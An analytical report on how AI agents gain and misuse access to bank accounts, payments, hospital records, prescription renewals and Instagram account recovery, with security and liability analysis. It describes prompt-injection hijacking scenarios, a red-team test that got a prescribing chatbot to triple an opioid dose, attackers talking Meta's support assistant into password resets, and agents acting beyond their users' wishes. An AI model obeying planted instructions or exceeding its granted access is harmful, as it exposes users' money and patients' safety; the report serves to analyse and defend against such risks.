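Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, and within weeks several large US firms said they would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Jamie Dimon announced the bank's position on its earnings call on 13 October. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) gives the terms at the next two banks. Mills reported Morgan Stanley's block in Axios on 22 October.

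| Firm | What it blocks or restricts | What it allows or plans | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents operating in its systems | A review once its own protective tools are ready | Its chief executive |
| Citigroup | Outside agents logging in or making transactions | Limited read-only access through certain data-sharing providers | The bank |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits | Payments that a person approves, once it has settled who is liable | Its chief executive |
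| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents logging in as clients | Controlled access without transfers | Its chief executive |
| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents on its platforms | No plan announced | Unnamed sources |

The restrictions all aim to stop agents from moving money, in line with the wider shift to read-only access. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that authorised connections can still read balances, and that JPMorgan is building its own service, Smart Cash, to sweep idle money to where it earns more. A sweep can follow a fixed rule, such as moving anything above $5,000 into savings, so it doesn't need an agent. The banks have a lot of money at stake. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on the $1.6 trillion that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold in interest-free deposits would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their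 combined earnings.

It is much less clear how many agents already have access to customers' accounts. Mills reports that outside agents have logged in with customers' credentials, some of them apparently acting on their own, but the report relies almost entirely on unnamed sources and gives no figures. Banks' on-the-record statements are milder. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", and a Chase spokesperson said only that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone.

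These accounts can all be true, because people use "unauthorised" and "rogue" for different things. Many of the unauthorised agents had passwords that their users gave them, as Mills confirmed in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Morgan Stanley could block such agents and still truthfully say it had seen no rogue ones. An agent that acts against its user's wishes would be much more serious, but the public evidence for such cases so far is a few sentences from unnamed sources.

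Schwab, the only firm to give a useful count, blocks Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS. That is very few for a broker with tens of millions of accounts, but the number could rise quickly. Among what PYMNTS's research arm calls "AI power users", 37% rely on AI more than on anything else to handle their finances, although these users by definition use AI more than most people. Mills' sources described banks' plans for the "day after" a serious incident, which would let a bank quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access to them.

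### How a signed payment works

Payment schemes for agents are meant to give an agent permission for one purchase, so that the agent never needs the customer's password or card number. Google published one such design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025, with support from more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120 by Friday, then goes to work. Under the first version of the protocol Google published, the purchase goes roughly as follows.

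1. The agent turns the request into an intent mandate, a digital document that describes what it may buy, any restriction on shops, and when the permission expires. The customer checks the mandate and signs it with a cryptographic key on their phone or computer.
2. The agent finds a pair of shoes and asks the shop for a cart. The shop fills in the items, price and delivery details and signs the cart, so nobody can alter them later without breaking the signature.
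3. A credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies a token for the payment. The agent can pass this on without handling the card number.
4. The shop compares the cart with the mandate. If it has doubts, it can require the customer to come back and confirm.
5. The card network and the customer's bank receive a separate payment mandate, which indicates that an agent took part and whether the customer was present. The bank can approve the payment, refuse it or check with the customer.

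When the customer is present, they sign the finished cart. This is safer because they see the exact shoes and price before paying, but the agent saves them less work.

The signatures let the shop and the bank verify that this customer approved this mandate and that nobody has changed it since. The signatures don't show why the agent picked these shoes. If an instruction planted on a web page has hijacked the agent, the agent could choose an accomplice's shop and pay $119 for shoes worth $40, and every signature would still be valid. It could also pass on the customer's address or shopping habits. It should not, however, be able to spend $500 or take more money after Friday.

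The agent also drafts the mandate, so someone who hijacks the agent early enough can widen the limits before the customer signs. A customer who approves ten mandates a day may stop reading them. The first version of the protocol also lets the mandate describe the purchase in ordinary words, which makes limits harder to check. A computer can reliably check that $119 is less than $120, but deciding whether a cart matches "good running shoes" takes judgement. If the customer caps each purchase at $100 but sets no limit on the total, a hijacked agent can still spend $2,000 in a day by making 20 purchases.

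Even so, the hijacker gets far less from a mandate than from a shared password. With the password, an agent can read years of statements, add a new payee and send as much as the bank lets the customer send, until somebody changes the password. A mandate resembles the capabilities Hardy proposed for his compiler, because it identifies one thing and authorises only that.

Card networks are building similar limits into the credential. Mastercard's version, Agent Pay, gives the agent a token in place of the card number. Trusted Agents' newsletter *The Agentic Shift* describes a pilot by Santander and Mastercard in which an agent bought a T-shirt under "predefined limits and permissions". The companies called it the first live payment by an agent within a regulated bank's framework. The purchase showed that the parts work together, but did not test whether the limits would hold against an attacker.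 In *Building trust and security in agentic commerce*, Mastercard accepts that the old assumptions about "intent, authentication, and liability" fail when an agent pays.

A bank taking part in such a scheme still has plenty to check. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation* lists identity, consent, fraud, the payee's identity and an auditable record. Mandates help most with consent and records, and less with checking the payee, because a dishonest shop can also sign a cart.

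### Six banks on shopping agents

On 22 September 2026 NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank warned in a joint report that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of privacy. The Express Tribune published Reuters' account of the report as *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). One risk the banks describe, similar to password sharing, is an agent that asks a customer for card details and types them straight into a website. That agent bypasses the signed mandate, and whoever hijacks it gets a card number that may work in other shops. The banks also warn of agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

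The six banks want to make shopping by agent possible and say customers are keen on it, but they complain that the technology has developed faster than industry standards and consumer protection. They plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data. They also want customers and merchants to be free to choose their services, and the different systems to work together.

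Disclosure would help the banks recognise agents, at least those from developers who follow the rules. It wouldn't help with criminals, who have every reason to make their agents pose as people. The banks also have a commercial interest, since they issue cards and lose business if agents steer customers to other ways of paying.

Agents are still a small part of shopping. John Lewis, a British retailer, said that 2.5% of searches came from AI agents in September, up from 0.3% a year earlier. That growth explains why the banks want rules soon, although a search carries much less risk than a purchase.

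### Who bears the loss

The law on wrong payments is based on the assumption that a person made them. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 generally limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer promptly reports a lost or stolen card or code. But if the customer gave someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

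If an agent with the customer's password misreads a bill and pays $900 instead of $90, the customer will struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised, because they gave the agent the password. Whether a court treats the agent as a person or as the customer's tool makes little difference. The customer may recover the money from the company that received it, but the bank has a good case for refusing to reimburse them.

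A hijacking is harder to classify because Congress wrote the Act to cover the theft of cards and codes, and someone who hijacks an agent may never have had either. The customer can argue that a thief caused the transfer and that they never gave the thief anything. The bank can answer that it received a valid password from an agent the customer had chosen and could not have known about the thief.

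Signed mandates would settle some of these disputes, because they are good evidence that an agent exceeded its authority. If an agent pays $300 under a $120 mandate, somebody in the chain accepted a payment they should have refused, and the records should help show who. But mandates are poor evidence that somebody manipulated the agent within its authority. If a planted instruction leads it to pay $119 for bad shoes, the purchase is still within the limits the customer signed.

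Bank of America is trying to write rules with the companies that build agents. Albu reports that the bank wants to avoid customers being unable to trace money an agent has moved, and that regulators have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions. Officials think legislation may be needed to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了* (2026).

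Regulators and the industry disagree about who should be responsible for AI in general. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators would hold the regulated financial institution primarily responsible, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI suppliers. The firms and suppliers most often preferred to decide case by case. That may work for large transfers, where both sides can afford a dispute, but few customers will pursue a shop, a bank and an AI developer over a $119 pair of shoes.

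## Agents in hospitals and health insurance

Agents in healthcare mostly fetch information and prepare work for a clinician or clerk to approve. Two US pilot schemes go further. One uses AI to help decide whether Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, will pay for a treatment. The other lets an AI system renew prescriptions.

### How many hospitals use agents

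Estimates of the share of US health organisations that have deployed agents range from 3% to 28%. The higher figure comes from a survey of 250 leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy, which the research firm Vanson Bourne ran for Imprivata. *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 28% had agents in production, 44% were piloting or testing them, and 21% planned to deploy them within a year. Imprivata has an interest in the results because it sells access security, including identity management for agents.

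The 3% figure comes from *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, published three weeks earlier by two consultants, McHugh and Higley (2026). The two sources probably count different things as agents. Imprivata's respondents also estimated that agents take part in 33% of clinical workflows, which is hard to reconcile with 28% of organisations having any in production. The respondents may have counted pilots or used the word "agent" loosely.

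The survey's most quoted figure, 72% for deployment without formal IT approval, includes deployment that happens only "at least occasionally" in Pennic's wording, or "at least sometimes" in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026). Bettelheim's report omits this qualification. A hospital where one department once skipped the approval process therefore counts the same as one with no process at all. The figure also covers all kinds of AI tools, so it doesn't measure the number of unapproved agents. Brinsa (2026), in *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, notes that Imprivata's report ends with a product pitch and omits the response rate and how Vanson Bourne recruited people.

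Other surveys do suggest that unapproved tools are common. In one by Wolters Kluwer (2026), 40% of health workers and administrators had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work, and nearly 20% had used one. In *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that 70% of 151 leaders had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge.

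Brinsa reports that, in Imprivata's survey, 35% of organisations run clinical agents under clinicians' delegated identities and 46% mix these with service accounts, which belong to software. Only 16% use service accounts alone. In most of these organisations, then, someone who hijacks an agent may get access to whatever a particular doctor or nurse can reach. Of the leaders surveyed, 86% were fairly confident that they could control their agents, but only 17% thought their existing identity systems would be adequate without changes.

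### A permission nobody withdrew

In 2024, an AI assistant transcribed a doctors' meeting at an Ontario hospital that had never approved the tool. The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter that sets out what the hospital reported.

A doctor who left a hospital in June 2023 was never taken off the invitation list for a regular online meeting of liver specialists. The invitations had been going to his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, a transcription assistant, on his own device. The assistant found the meeting in his personal calendar and joined it on 23 September. It then emailed a summary and a transcript that included the names, diagnoses and treatments of seven patients.

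When the hospital contacted the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 replied that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former doctor to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he did not respond. The commissioner's office advised the hospital to ask Otter directly to delete it. The office also recommended that the hospital audit how it removes departing staff's access, including calendar invitations, and use a virtual lobby where the host admits each meeting participant manually.

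The assistant used a valid calendar invitation that should have ended 15 months earlier. Nobody attacked the hospital or the assistant, and the assistant didn't have to get round a refusal, as an OpenAI research agent did on an Australian health-spending portal in June 2026. A calendar invitation is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like a permission, but this one gave its holder access to patient information every time the doctors met. Least privilege requires somebody to withdraw access when it is no longer needed, and a hospital can do that only for access it knows it has given.

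### Scheduling and billing

Scheduling is usually the least dangerous job to give an agent. The agent can offer, book and move appointments, normally without a clinician's sign-off, since a receptionist could make the same changes. Staff and patients notice most mistakes quickly, but some still matter. Brinsa gives the example of an agent that moves an appointment without taking into account why it was urgent. A hijacker could cancel a whole week of clinics. Imprivata's *Securing the Rise of Agentic AI in Healthcare* warns that, even without an attacker, a runaway agent could disrupt scheduling, pharmacy and laboratory work much as ransomware does.

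A billing agent can read the notes, choose the codes for each treatment and prepare a claim for the insurer. The hospital decides whether a person checks each claim before it goes out, and is responsible for claims made in its name. Imprivata lists improper claims and diverted payments among the risks. To divert payments, a hijacker would need an agent that can change bank details. A billing agent doesn't need that permission to prepare claims, so the hospital can withhold it.

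### ChatGPT's connection to patient records

OpenAI now lets hospitals connect ChatGPT to patient records held in software from Epic, a major supplier to US hospitals. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the connection on 1 September, with seven launch partners, including HCA Healthcare, Boston Children's Hospital and UCSF. A doctor can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT summarises the record and points to the relevant parts of the chart.

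OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the connection as "currently read-only". ChatGPT can't use it to change a record, place an order or message a patient, so clinicians have nothing to sign, but they remain responsible for checking the record and deciding on care. The hospital's administrators set up the connection and choose who may use it. Each clinician then logs in with their own Epic account and delegates their access to ChatGPT, which can open only the charts that the clinician may open. Charles Schwab's planned access point for its clients' agents would work in much the same way.

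A hijacker who takes over a doctor's agent could still learn a lot, because hospitals often let doctors open many more charts than they will need on a given day. They do this because patients arrive unexpectedly and staff cover for each other. An instruction planted in a referral letter might lead the agent to look up other patients. Experts told Bettelheim that an outsider could similarly take over an agent that works under a doctor and use it to find sensitive information and move between clinical systems.

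The hijacker would also need a way to get the information out. The Epic connection can't send anything to anyone, but OpenAI's healthcare product supports connections to Slack, Google Drive and other business software. If the hospital lets the agent post or share files through one of those, the agent could read a chart in Epic and pass it on. The hospital therefore has to consider all the agent's connections together.

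OpenAI had physicians rate ChatGPT's responses in 27 clinical uses of connected records, and 99.1% of the 4,363 ratings were "safe", leaving about 40 that were not. The exercise measured the quality of ordinary answers and did not test how the system behaves when a stranger has planted an instruction in the record.

### Why altered records are a different danger

Some agents draft notes, update medication lists or prepare orders. As a safeguard, their work usually takes effect only after a clinician signs it. This safeguard can fail if an agent runs under a doctor's identity and the records system doesn't require a separate signature, because the system may then accept the agent's change as the doctor's own. Brinsa argues that an agent allowed to read a record should not be able to amend it merely because the same application offers both functions.

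Theft and alteration of medical records harm patients in different ways. When thieves copy records, as they did in the 2024 breach at the claims processor Change Healthcare, patients face fraud and embarrassment, and nobody can make the information secret again. But the original records are still accurate, so doctors can keep using them to treat patients.

A hijacked agent can physically injure a patient by altering a medical record. Suppose it deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's chart. The next doctor checks the chart, finds no allergy and prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The hospital's automatic allergy check misses the error because it uses the same allergy list, and the patient has a severe reaction.

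Alterations are also hard to undo. If the agent has changed 200 charts over three weeks, the hospital could restore a backup from before the attack, but it would lose three weeks of genuine notes and test results. To find and remove only the false entries, it needs logs that distinguish the agent's entries from the doctor's, which it may not have if the agent was using the doctor's login. Until the hospital has identified the false entries, its doctors can't fully trust any chart the agent was able to change.

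Bettelheim says agents with broad access could delete information, change passwords and modify doctors' orders. HIT Consultant, writing about Imprivata's product for agents, adds that they could corrupt medication lists. These are warnings, some from a company that sells the remedy, not reports of injured patients. They are still a reason for hospitals to be much slower to give agents write access than read access, though read access is also risky.

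### Medicare's prior authorisation pilot

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. A hospital's agent can collect the supporting documents and fill in the request, and a staff member can check it before submitting it. On the insurer's side, AI can help decide whether to approve the request.

Traditional Medicare rarely required such approval until 1 January 2026, when it started a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, hired six technology companies to review requests for services it suspects of being wasteful, such as steroid injections in the spine. CMS invited the companies to use AI, which could mean either a conventional statistical model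 or an agent.

The AI may recommend denying a treatment, but a clinician must review every denial and make the decision. This protects patients from wrongful denials much better than it protects Medicare from wrongful approvals. If a company let its system approve requests with no clinician involved, someone who manipulated the system could get fraudulent treatments approved without triggering a review.

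The companies also have a financial reason to refuse, because Medicare pays them a share of the spending they prevent. But they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, and low quality scores reduce their pay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

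Many of the known problems have been delays. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. CMS had also learned that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, and in March it questioned the pattern of denials at the Washington contractor. The New Jersey and Arizona companies replied that they had fixed most of the problems, which they blamed largely on a rushed start. The rule about clinicians doesn't protect against a backlog, because nobody has to review a request that is still in the queue.

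CMS's letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the group's article on an earlier release of about 1,000 pages, describes widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious about the later letters, which do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two weeks.

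Patients have received fewer of the targeted treatments. *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) presents a study by researchers at Brown and the University of Minnesota, and *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the figures. Over the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states and other targeted services by about 20%, while services outside the pilot did not change significantly. Part of the drop may be the reduction in wasteful treatment that CMS wanted, but wrongful denials or doctors giving up on a slow approval process could also have caused it.

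The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but the stopgap spending law that keeps it going expires on 11 December 2026. A House committee has approved a bill that would cut off the pilot's funding, though the bill has since stalled.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI make a medical decision without a doctor's signature. Its commerce department waived certain rules for a year-long trial with Doctronic, a health technology start-up (Fortune, 2026). The trial is meant to automate routine prescription renewals that follow medical guidelines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically do not allow this, but that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan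 to intervene.

The Next Web (2026) reports that physicians review every renewal in the first of the pilot's three phases but only 5% to 10% in the last. If physicians chose those cases at random, a single wrong renewal would have a 90% to 95% chance of escaping review. With ten wrong renewals, they would have roughly a 40% to 65% chance of seeing at least one. Sampling can therefore reveal a repeated fault, but it doesn't protect individual patients well.

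In March 2026 the security company Mindgard published a test of Doctronic's AI. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the testers got it to triple a patient's dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and spread conspiracy theories about vaccines. The testers said the flaws persisted after they alerted Doctronic in January. MedCity News (2026) points out that Mindgard sells tools for finding such flaws.

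The Next Web notes that Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, not the live renewal system, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have obtained a false prescription through the pilot. Doctronic and the state replied that the pilot excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin and has further safeguards. The exclusion is a strong protection if software outside the model enforces it.

The test also exposed a weakness in relying on a doctor's signature. According to SC Media, most of the manipulations lasted only one session, but an altered dose could get into the visit notes and go to a human clinician for approval. The note would look ordinary, so the clinician might miss the error unless they compared the note with the original prescription.

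Comparing them requires access to the patient's earlier records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require Doctronic to have access to records from the patient's usual in-person provider. Fuller records could help the system notice that another doctor had stopped the drug. They would also give a hijacker more to read, so a change that makes the agent's decisions safer can also increase the damage a hijacker could do. Read-only access to one patient's record during one renewal would provide most of the benefit with much less risk.

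Doctors' organisations have objected mainly to the lack of oversight. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical licensing board to push for stronger safeguards. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. Utah has expanded its programme instead. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

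### Patients' own agents

Patients are starting to use their own agents, and hospitals face much the same choice as banks. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, says health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*).

Patients have good reasons to want help with their records. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a product for patients' own data, in January 2026, its applications chief, Fidji Simo, said a junior doctor had prescribed her a standard antibiotic while she was in hospital. ChatGPT warned her, based on her medical history, that the drug could reactivate a serious earlier infection, and the doctor was relieved that she spoke up (Fortune, 2026). This is a company's story about its own product, but it shows why read-only access can be worth having.

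The companies disagree about who should control that access. Outsource Accelerator quotes Kristen Valdes, head of the health data company b.well, who believes in "the consumer being completely in charge". An Epic executive argues that AI for patients belongs inside the hospital's records system, where Epic's assistant, Emmie, can guide patients through tasks. This makes it easier for the hospital to limit and log the agent's actions, and it also keeps patients using Epic's product.

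A patient's login usually opens only one chart, so giving an agent access to it exposes fewer records than giving an agent access to a doctor's. The login may open more charts if the patient also manages care for a child or an elderly parent. Patients generally can't change a diagnosis or order a drug, but they can message a doctor, request a renewal and report what they are taking. A hijacked agent could therefore tell the doctor, in the patient's name, that the patient had stopped taking a blood thinner. If the agent had the patient's password, the hospital, like a bank, might be unable to tell whether the patient or the agent wrote the message.

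## Agents that grant, restore or administer access

A patient's agent can use only the access the patient already has. The hospital may also run its own agent to reset forgotten passwords, set up accounts for new staff or change the rules for logging in. That agent can create new permissions and take away existing ones.

### Why controlling access differs from having it

A company with 5,000 employees might have one agent that can read the sales database and another that can only reset employees' passwords. Their lists of permissions look equally short. Someone who hijacks the sales agent gets sales data, and loses that access when the company shuts the agent down. With the password agent, a hijacker could reset the finance director's password, log in and pay invoices, then do the same with the head of personnel and read everyone's file. Unless something limits whose passwords the agent can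 reset, the hijacker can get into everything that any of the 5,000 employees can open.

The damage can also continue after the company shuts down a hijacked agent. Any accounts the agent created still work, and they look like accounts an administrator set up properly. The company has to find every account, password and permission the agent created or changed and reverse the malicious changes, preferably before the attacker uses that access to create more accounts.

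Least privilege therefore has to cover the access an agent can grant as well as the access it has. In Microsoft's directory service, Entra, a help desk administrator can reset an ordinary employee's password but not that of a global administrator, who controls the whole directory. The same limit would apply to an agent in the help desk role, however convincing the request it received. A hijacked agent could still reset the passwords of ordinary employees who pay suppliers or read patients' records.

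Taking access away can be as harmful as granting it. A mistaken login rule could lock every doctor out of a hospital's records at once. Because of this kind of risk, Microsoft advises customers to exempt a few emergency accounts from such rules.

Agents can cause such harm without an attacker. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, recounts a March 2026 report by The Information that one of Meta's in-house agents had caused a serious security incident by exposing sensitive user data to unauthorised people.

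### Which agents recommend and which act

Access reviews are the most cautious use of these agents. Companies periodically ask managers whether each person still needs the access they have, and managers find the job tedious. Microsoft's Access Review Agent gathers information about each person's access, recommends keeping or removing it, and leaves the decision to the manager. A manager with 300 permissions to review may accept every recommendation, so someone who manipulated the agent might keep an old account that should have been removed, but could not use the agent to create a new one.

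Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent is an intermediate case, because it can write login rules but an administrator must turn them on before anyone's access changes. It looks for people and applications that a company's rules don't cover, such as a new employee who can log in with a password alone. In the version released in 2025, the agent proposed changes for an administrator to approve. It could create new rules itself, but only in "report-only" mode, in which Entra, Microsoft's identity service, records what a rule would have done without enforcing it.

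Help desk agents often carry out requests as well as answer questions. Password resets are so common that companies were automating them long before language models. ServiceNow, whose software many large organisations use to handle internal requests, offers a chat assistant that can reset passwords. The security of these resets depends on how the system checks who is asking.

Meta (2026) made its support assistant available worldwide on Facebook and Instagram in March, saying it could reset passwords and update profile settings on a user's behalf, typically responding in under five seconds. The company had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta's *Customer support* page also lists changing contact information and setting up two-factor authentication among the assistant's functions. Two-factor authentication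 requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from the user's phone.

Whether an agent acts alone depends more on the urgency of the task than on its risk. An access review can wait a week for a manager, so the agent only needs to recommend a decision. Someone who has lost an account wants it back today, and a company with billions of users would lose most of the benefit of automation if an employee had to approve each case. Agents are therefore most likely to act alone in account recovery, where an impostor has the most to gain.

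### Why Meta automated account recovery

Account recovery lets people in when they can't pass the normal login, so an account is no more secure than its recovery process. Stricter checks keep out more impostors, but they also shut out more real owners who have lost their phone or email address.

Recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to the security site Cybersecguru, quoted in Krebs (2026). Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that AI helped raise the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year. A relative rise of 30% would take a success rate from, say, 50% to 65%, which would matter a great deal to the people who got their accounts back. But a process that gave an account to anyone who asked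 would have an even higher success rate, so the figure means little without the number of impostors the process let in.

### The Instagram takeovers

Meta gave its official account of the incident in letters to state attorneys general, including one to Nebraska dated 5 June, *Incident Notification* (2026). The letter concerns High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool that people locked out of Instagram could ask to email them a password reset link. The system should have sent the link only to an address already associated with the account, but it sent links to other addresses that the requester supplied. The requester could then set a new password and, if the account had no two-factor authentication, log in.

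The hackers' videos show a slightly different sequence. In the video Krebs describes, the attacker made their connection appear to come from near the owner's home and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to the new address, and the attacker repeated the code to the assistant, which then offered a password reset. According to eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account*, the news site TechCrunch checked the public inbox shown in the video and verified that it had received the code.

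The code showed only that the person asking could read email at the address they had just typed in. A thief could do that as easily as the owner, so the code was no evidence that the attacker owned the account. A code sent to an address or phone number already on file would have provided that evidence.

Location was also weak evidence, because anyone can make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) points out that Meta promoted its improved recognition of familiar locations when it announced the assistant. In March, Meta had described an AI system that stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. If an attacker appears to be in the owner's home town, the login no longer seems to come from a new location.

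The takeovers began on 17 April 2026, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), and Meta discovered them 44 days later, on 31 May, the day instructions began to spread widely on Telegram. Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links that the faulty path had generated. It later made affected users pass a security check and choose new passwords.

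The start and end of that period are both somewhat uncertain. Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March, according to 404 Media reporting cited by Engadget. This doesn't show that anyone used it that early, but Meta's count would miss any accounts stolen before 17 April. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. But The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) relays TechCrunch's report that more users lost access to their accounts the next day, while people in the same Telegram channels said the method still worked. Some of them told others that Meta had removed only the button that opened the tool, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*.

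The Telegram users' claims that the method still worked are weak evidence, because some of them were advertising stolen accounts for sale and customers would pay more for a working method. The users who lost access are more credible, but Meta was resetting passwords and sending warnings at the same time, and a forced reset can look a lot like an attack to the account's owner. The reports do not establish that the method survived the shutdown, and the main evidence that it stopped working is Meta's own statement.

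Many of the thieves wanted short usernames claimed by Instagram's first users, which sell for thousands of dollars. The hackers claimed to have taken a group of them with a resale value of more than $500,000. Others wanted an audience, and somebody posted pro-Iranian images on the dormant Obama White House account and the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed to reporters that the Obama White House account was hacked but disputed that this method was responsible, so the best-known example may have involved a different method.

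### What the figure of 20,225 counts

Maine's listing gives a total of 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. Meta reported 37 in Nebraska. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta counted people who met three conditions: someone had reset their password through the tool, they had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably got into their account. Meta calls the resulting count an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the real owners, as SecurityWeek also explains. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, an article in the newsletter This Week in Security, instead reports "at least 20,225", which presents the upper bound as a minimum.

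The figure works out to an average of about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days, though the daily number probably varied, because the method became much better known at the end. Meta later identified the affected accounts, so it presumably had records of resets going to unfamiliar addresses. Routinely comparing those addresses with the ones on file might have exposed the fault in April.

The number is an upper bound only on the group Meta chose to count. It leaves out people whose passwords the attackers reset but whose accounts they could not enter, and friends and customers whose private messages were in a stolen account. Meta warned in its *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users from June, that the intruder might also have had access to Facebook and Threads accounts connected to the Instagram one. Meta told Nebraska it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders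 had looked at. They could have seen birth dates, contact details and direct messages.

In that notice, Meta attributed the incident to "a bug in our account recovery system" and referred to High Touch Support only as "the tool the unauthorized party used", so users would not have learned from it that AI was involved.

### Whether two-factor authentication protected users

Meta says an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the account lacked two-factor authentication. The hackers also told their followers that the method failed on accounts that had it. Meta and the hackers had opposite interests, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. Krebs thinks even a code sent by text message would probably have stopped the attack. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to clarify that attackers had triggered resets on protected accounts but had not gotten into them.

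Tangermann wrote that changing the email address allowed the hackers to complete two-factor authentication, probably confusing two different codes. The code in the video went to the attacker's inbox and confirmed the new email address. A second factor on Instagram normally comes from the owner's phone, and changing the email address does not redirect it.

Jane Manchun Wong's report is harder to dismiss. Wong, a researcher known for finding unreleased features in apps, said that hackers took a secondary account with a four-letter username even though two-factor authentication was on, according to Android Authority. The password on Wong's main account was also changed, which is consistent with attackers resetting it but not getting into the account. The loss of the secondary account does not fit that pattern, unless the thief used another method. Meta's count of 20,225 accounts can't show whether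 attackers also broke into protected accounts, because it includes only accounts without two-factor authentication.

On balance, two-factor authentication protected most of the people who used it, because the assistant could arrange a new password but could not bypass the second factor, which stayed on the owner's phone. That protection would disappear if Meta also let the assistant replace a lost second factor. People will ask for this because they often get locked out by losing a phone, and help desks at many companies already do it for their staff.

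### Three explanations of the failure

Most press accounts attributed the failure to the chatbot's conversation with the hackers. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* described hackers successfully asking the chatbot to change an address, and *this week in security* wrote that they had "repeatedly tricked" it. Meta told Nebraska that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in a separate code path had stopped the system from properly checking the address. Both accounts could be true, because a person in the chat window sees only the assistant and not the software behind it, but they suggest different repairs.

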